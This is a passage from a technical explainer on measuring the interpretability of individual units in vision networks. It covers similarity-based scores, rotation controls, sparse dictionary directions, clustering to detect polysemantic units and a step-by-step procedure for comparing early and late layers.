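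Suppose, for example, that two images have a similarity of 0.8 if they show the same object, plus 0.2 if they have the same colour. A unit that detects birds perfectly would have an average pairwise similarity of 0.8 if the birds all differ in colour, while a unit that detects yellow perfectly would have only 0.2 if the objects all differ.

The matching task is less vulnerable because the yellow image still resembles the yellow set more than the other image does. A program that chose the better match would be right every time for both units. But the machine score depends on the size of the difference in similarity. If α were set so that the bird unit scored 0.98, the yellow unit would score only 0.73.

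The human data don't show whether DreamSim has such a bias. The correlation of 0.80 pools units from many layers, so agreement could be weaker in early layers, and it includes no first-layer units. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) still uses the machine score, but takes its convolutional units only from late layers of a VGG-19 and a ResNet-50.

Klindt and colleagues show that the best definition of similarity may change with depth. They compared three definitions:

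- colour, based on the average colour of each image
- LPIPS, which compares the activation maps that two images produce in several layers of an image classifier
- class labels, which count two images as similar only if they have the same label

Klindt and colleagues tested LPIPS against the 2023 human data for four parts of a ResNet50. Its predictions matched people's choices best in the earlier parts, with an AUC of up to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance. That is far from perfect, but we would expect a measure that recognises only objects to do best in the later parts. They therefore used LPIPS only for an early layer in their remaining experiments on this kind of network.

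The 2025 score from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* needs more checking, because it averages similarity over pairs, as in the bird and yellow example. Before using any of these scores to compare layers, a researcher could collect yellow images of many objects and images of one object in many colours. If the model gives the yellow set a much lower score than the single-object set, it will also underrate early units.

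### Rotating the units of a layer

Broden has over a thousand concepts, so some units might match one by luck. Bau and colleagues tested this by randomly mixing the units of AlexNet's fifth layer. They replaced the vector a of 256 values at each location with Qa, where Q is a random rotation, which preserves lengths and angles.

A rotation of just two units shows the effect. Suppose that one unit has the value y for yellow and another has the value s for stripes. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the new values are

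(y + s) / √2 and (s − y) / √2

The unit on the left now responds to both yellow and stripes, and the one on the right responds to stripes only where there is little yellow. The two values together still contain all the original information, because the next layer could reverse the rotation.

After a full rotation, the layer had 80% fewer distinct detectors. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the amount of rotation. If most directions in the layer matched a concept equally well, the number of detectors would have stayed about the same.

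Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on a larger set of scenes. The rotation made detectors less common in both. The researchers also retrained the top layers of the scene network with and without the rotation. Accuracy was 51.7% with rotated units and 51.9% with the original ones, so a network can do its task almost equally well with far fewer detectors.

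These experiments show that the method detects something specific to the units in late layers. To compare layers, a researcher should rotate each layer several times and report how many more detectors the original units yield than the rotated ones. Early layers may lose fewer detectors under rotation, because a mixture of small colour filters often still responds to colour. A small loss would then mean that colour matches are easy to obtain in that layer, so they should be given less weight.

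Rotation can't reveal a detector that the method misses. If a colour is so common that no unit can pass the IoU cutoff, the number of detectors for it will be zero before and after rotation. The control is therefore more informative when used with precision corrected for chance, or with a matching task that needs no labels.

Randomness in training can also cause differences between layers. Zhou and colleagues trained an AlexNet three more times from new starting weights and found similar numbers of detectors each time. A large gap between layers is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run, although researchers should confirm this for the early layers as well.

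### Replacing units with learned directions

If early units scored badly because they mixed several patterns, separating the patterns should help. *Dictionary learning* attempts this by finding a set of directions, each a weighted combination of units, that together reproduce a layer's activity. Sparse autoencoders are one such method. Colin and colleagues used another, which arranges the layer's activations for many images in a table A and approximates it as

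A ≈ Z Dᵀ

Each column of D is a direction, and Z records how strongly each image activates each direction. Neither can contain negative numbers.

For each of 80 units per network, they learned ten directions from the 300 images that activated the unit most. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest for those images. Participants then did the matching task with either the unit or its direction. These are the results with the control for class labels:

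| Network | Accuracy, units | Accuracy, directions | Correlation with depth, units | Correlation with depth, directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Participants did better with directions in both networks. Colin and colleagues conclude that the advantage grows with depth, because only the correlations for directions were significant. If they are right, mixing is a bigger problem in late layers than in early ones and can't be the main reason for low scores in early layers.

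That conclusion needs a direct test of the difference between the correlations. Treating the two conditions as independent gives a difference of roughly 1.7 standard errors for the ResNet50 and 1.0 for the VGG16, neither of which is strong evidence. The units were a random sample, while each direction was the most common of ten, so part of the directions' advantage may come from this selection.

Other studies differ on how much directions help. Klindt and colleagues found a clear advantage in an early layer, and Gorton's sparse autoencoders separated several mixed early units in InceptionV1. But Zimmermann and colleagues applied the machine score to two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic improvement over the original units. Klindt and colleagues also found that directions outperformed single units in untrained networks, so some of the advantage may come from grouping similar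 images, regardless of what the network has learned.

Comparing units alone can even change which network looks more interpretable. The ResNet50 beat the VGG16 when participants judged directions but not when they judged units. Colin and colleagues measured how closely each direction d matches a single unit with

(√m − |d|₁ / |d|₂) / (√m − 1)

where m is the number of units in the layer, |d|₁ is the sum of the direction's weights and |d|₂ is its length. The value is 1 if the direction uses only one unit and 0 if it uses all units equally. The average was 0.40 for the ResNet50 and 0.45 for the VGG16, so the ResNet50 spreads its patterns over more units. Two layers of the same network could differ in the same way, and a comparison based only on units would then penalise the layer with more spreading.

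### Telling mixtures from single concepts

A researcher can check whether a unit responds to a mixture of concepts by grouping the images that activate it most. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) did this for a late layer of Inception V3 in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*. They took the 100 images that activated a unit most, grouped those whose activations in that layer were close together, and ignored groups of fewer than five images.

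One unit's images formed two groups, apples and sports scenes. Another unit responded to elliptical shapes from many categories, and its images formed a single group. Both units would have looked mixed if judged by class labels, but only the apple and sports unit was polysemantic.

A third unit responded to underwater scenes. Some of its images showed coral and others showed scuba divers, so they formed one group or two depending on the chosen distance. The number of groups is therefore partly the researcher's decision, and O'Mahony and colleagues adjust the distance for each layer. If they set a stricter distance for one layer, that layer will seem to have more polysemantic units.

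The result also depends on how the researcher measures distance between images. The images that activate a unit that detects yellow would form dozens of groups if sorted by object, but only one if sorted by colour. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* uses separate measures for how clear a unit's common theme is and whether its examples show several distinct subjects. Separate measures are particularly useful for early units, which may have a single subject that is hard to see.

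### A procedure for a disputed layer

Suppose that an early layer scores lower than a late one, and a researcher wants to know why. The following steps use the same settings in both layers:

1. Draw units at random from each layer. Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference of 10 percentage points between two networks takes about 86 units from each, with 30 answers per unit. A comparison between two layers needs a similar number. Colin and colleagues had only 80 units across 43 layers of the ResNet50, too few to judge any one layer.
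2. Have people do the matching task with crops the size of the receptive field, and take the weakly activating crops from the same classes as the strongly activating ones.
3. Score each unit against every concept in the dataset, using precision corrected for chance, and repeat this after random rotations of the layer.
4. Group each unit's strongest crops by colour, by texture and by object.
5. Test the most likely explanation on new images that vary one property at a time.

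The combination of results shows which explanation fits:

| Test | Low-level concept in the dataset | Concept missing from the dataset | Polysemantic unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet consistency score | low | low or high | low or high |
| Match with the concept dataset | strong for one colour or texture | weak, or partial for concepts that look alike | partial for several unrelated concepts |
| Matching task | well above chance | well above chance | often above chance |
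| Groups of strongest crops | one group by colour or texture | one group by some visible property | several groups with nothing in common |
| New images | the property alone activates the unit | a newly drawn pattern activates the unit | each subject activates the unit separately |

Mu and Andreas's vertical-rail unit, whose formula looked like a mixture, is an example of the middle column. A researcher could draw plain vertical bars and check whether they activate the unit. If the bars did, the researcher should add "vertical rails" to the list of concepts and score every layer again.

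Some units will fail all the tests. Their images form no group, people match them at close to chance, and no new pattern activates them reliably. The early layer really is harder to interpret if these units and polysemantic ones are still more common there after the missing concepts have been added. If the difference disappears, the original measure caused it.
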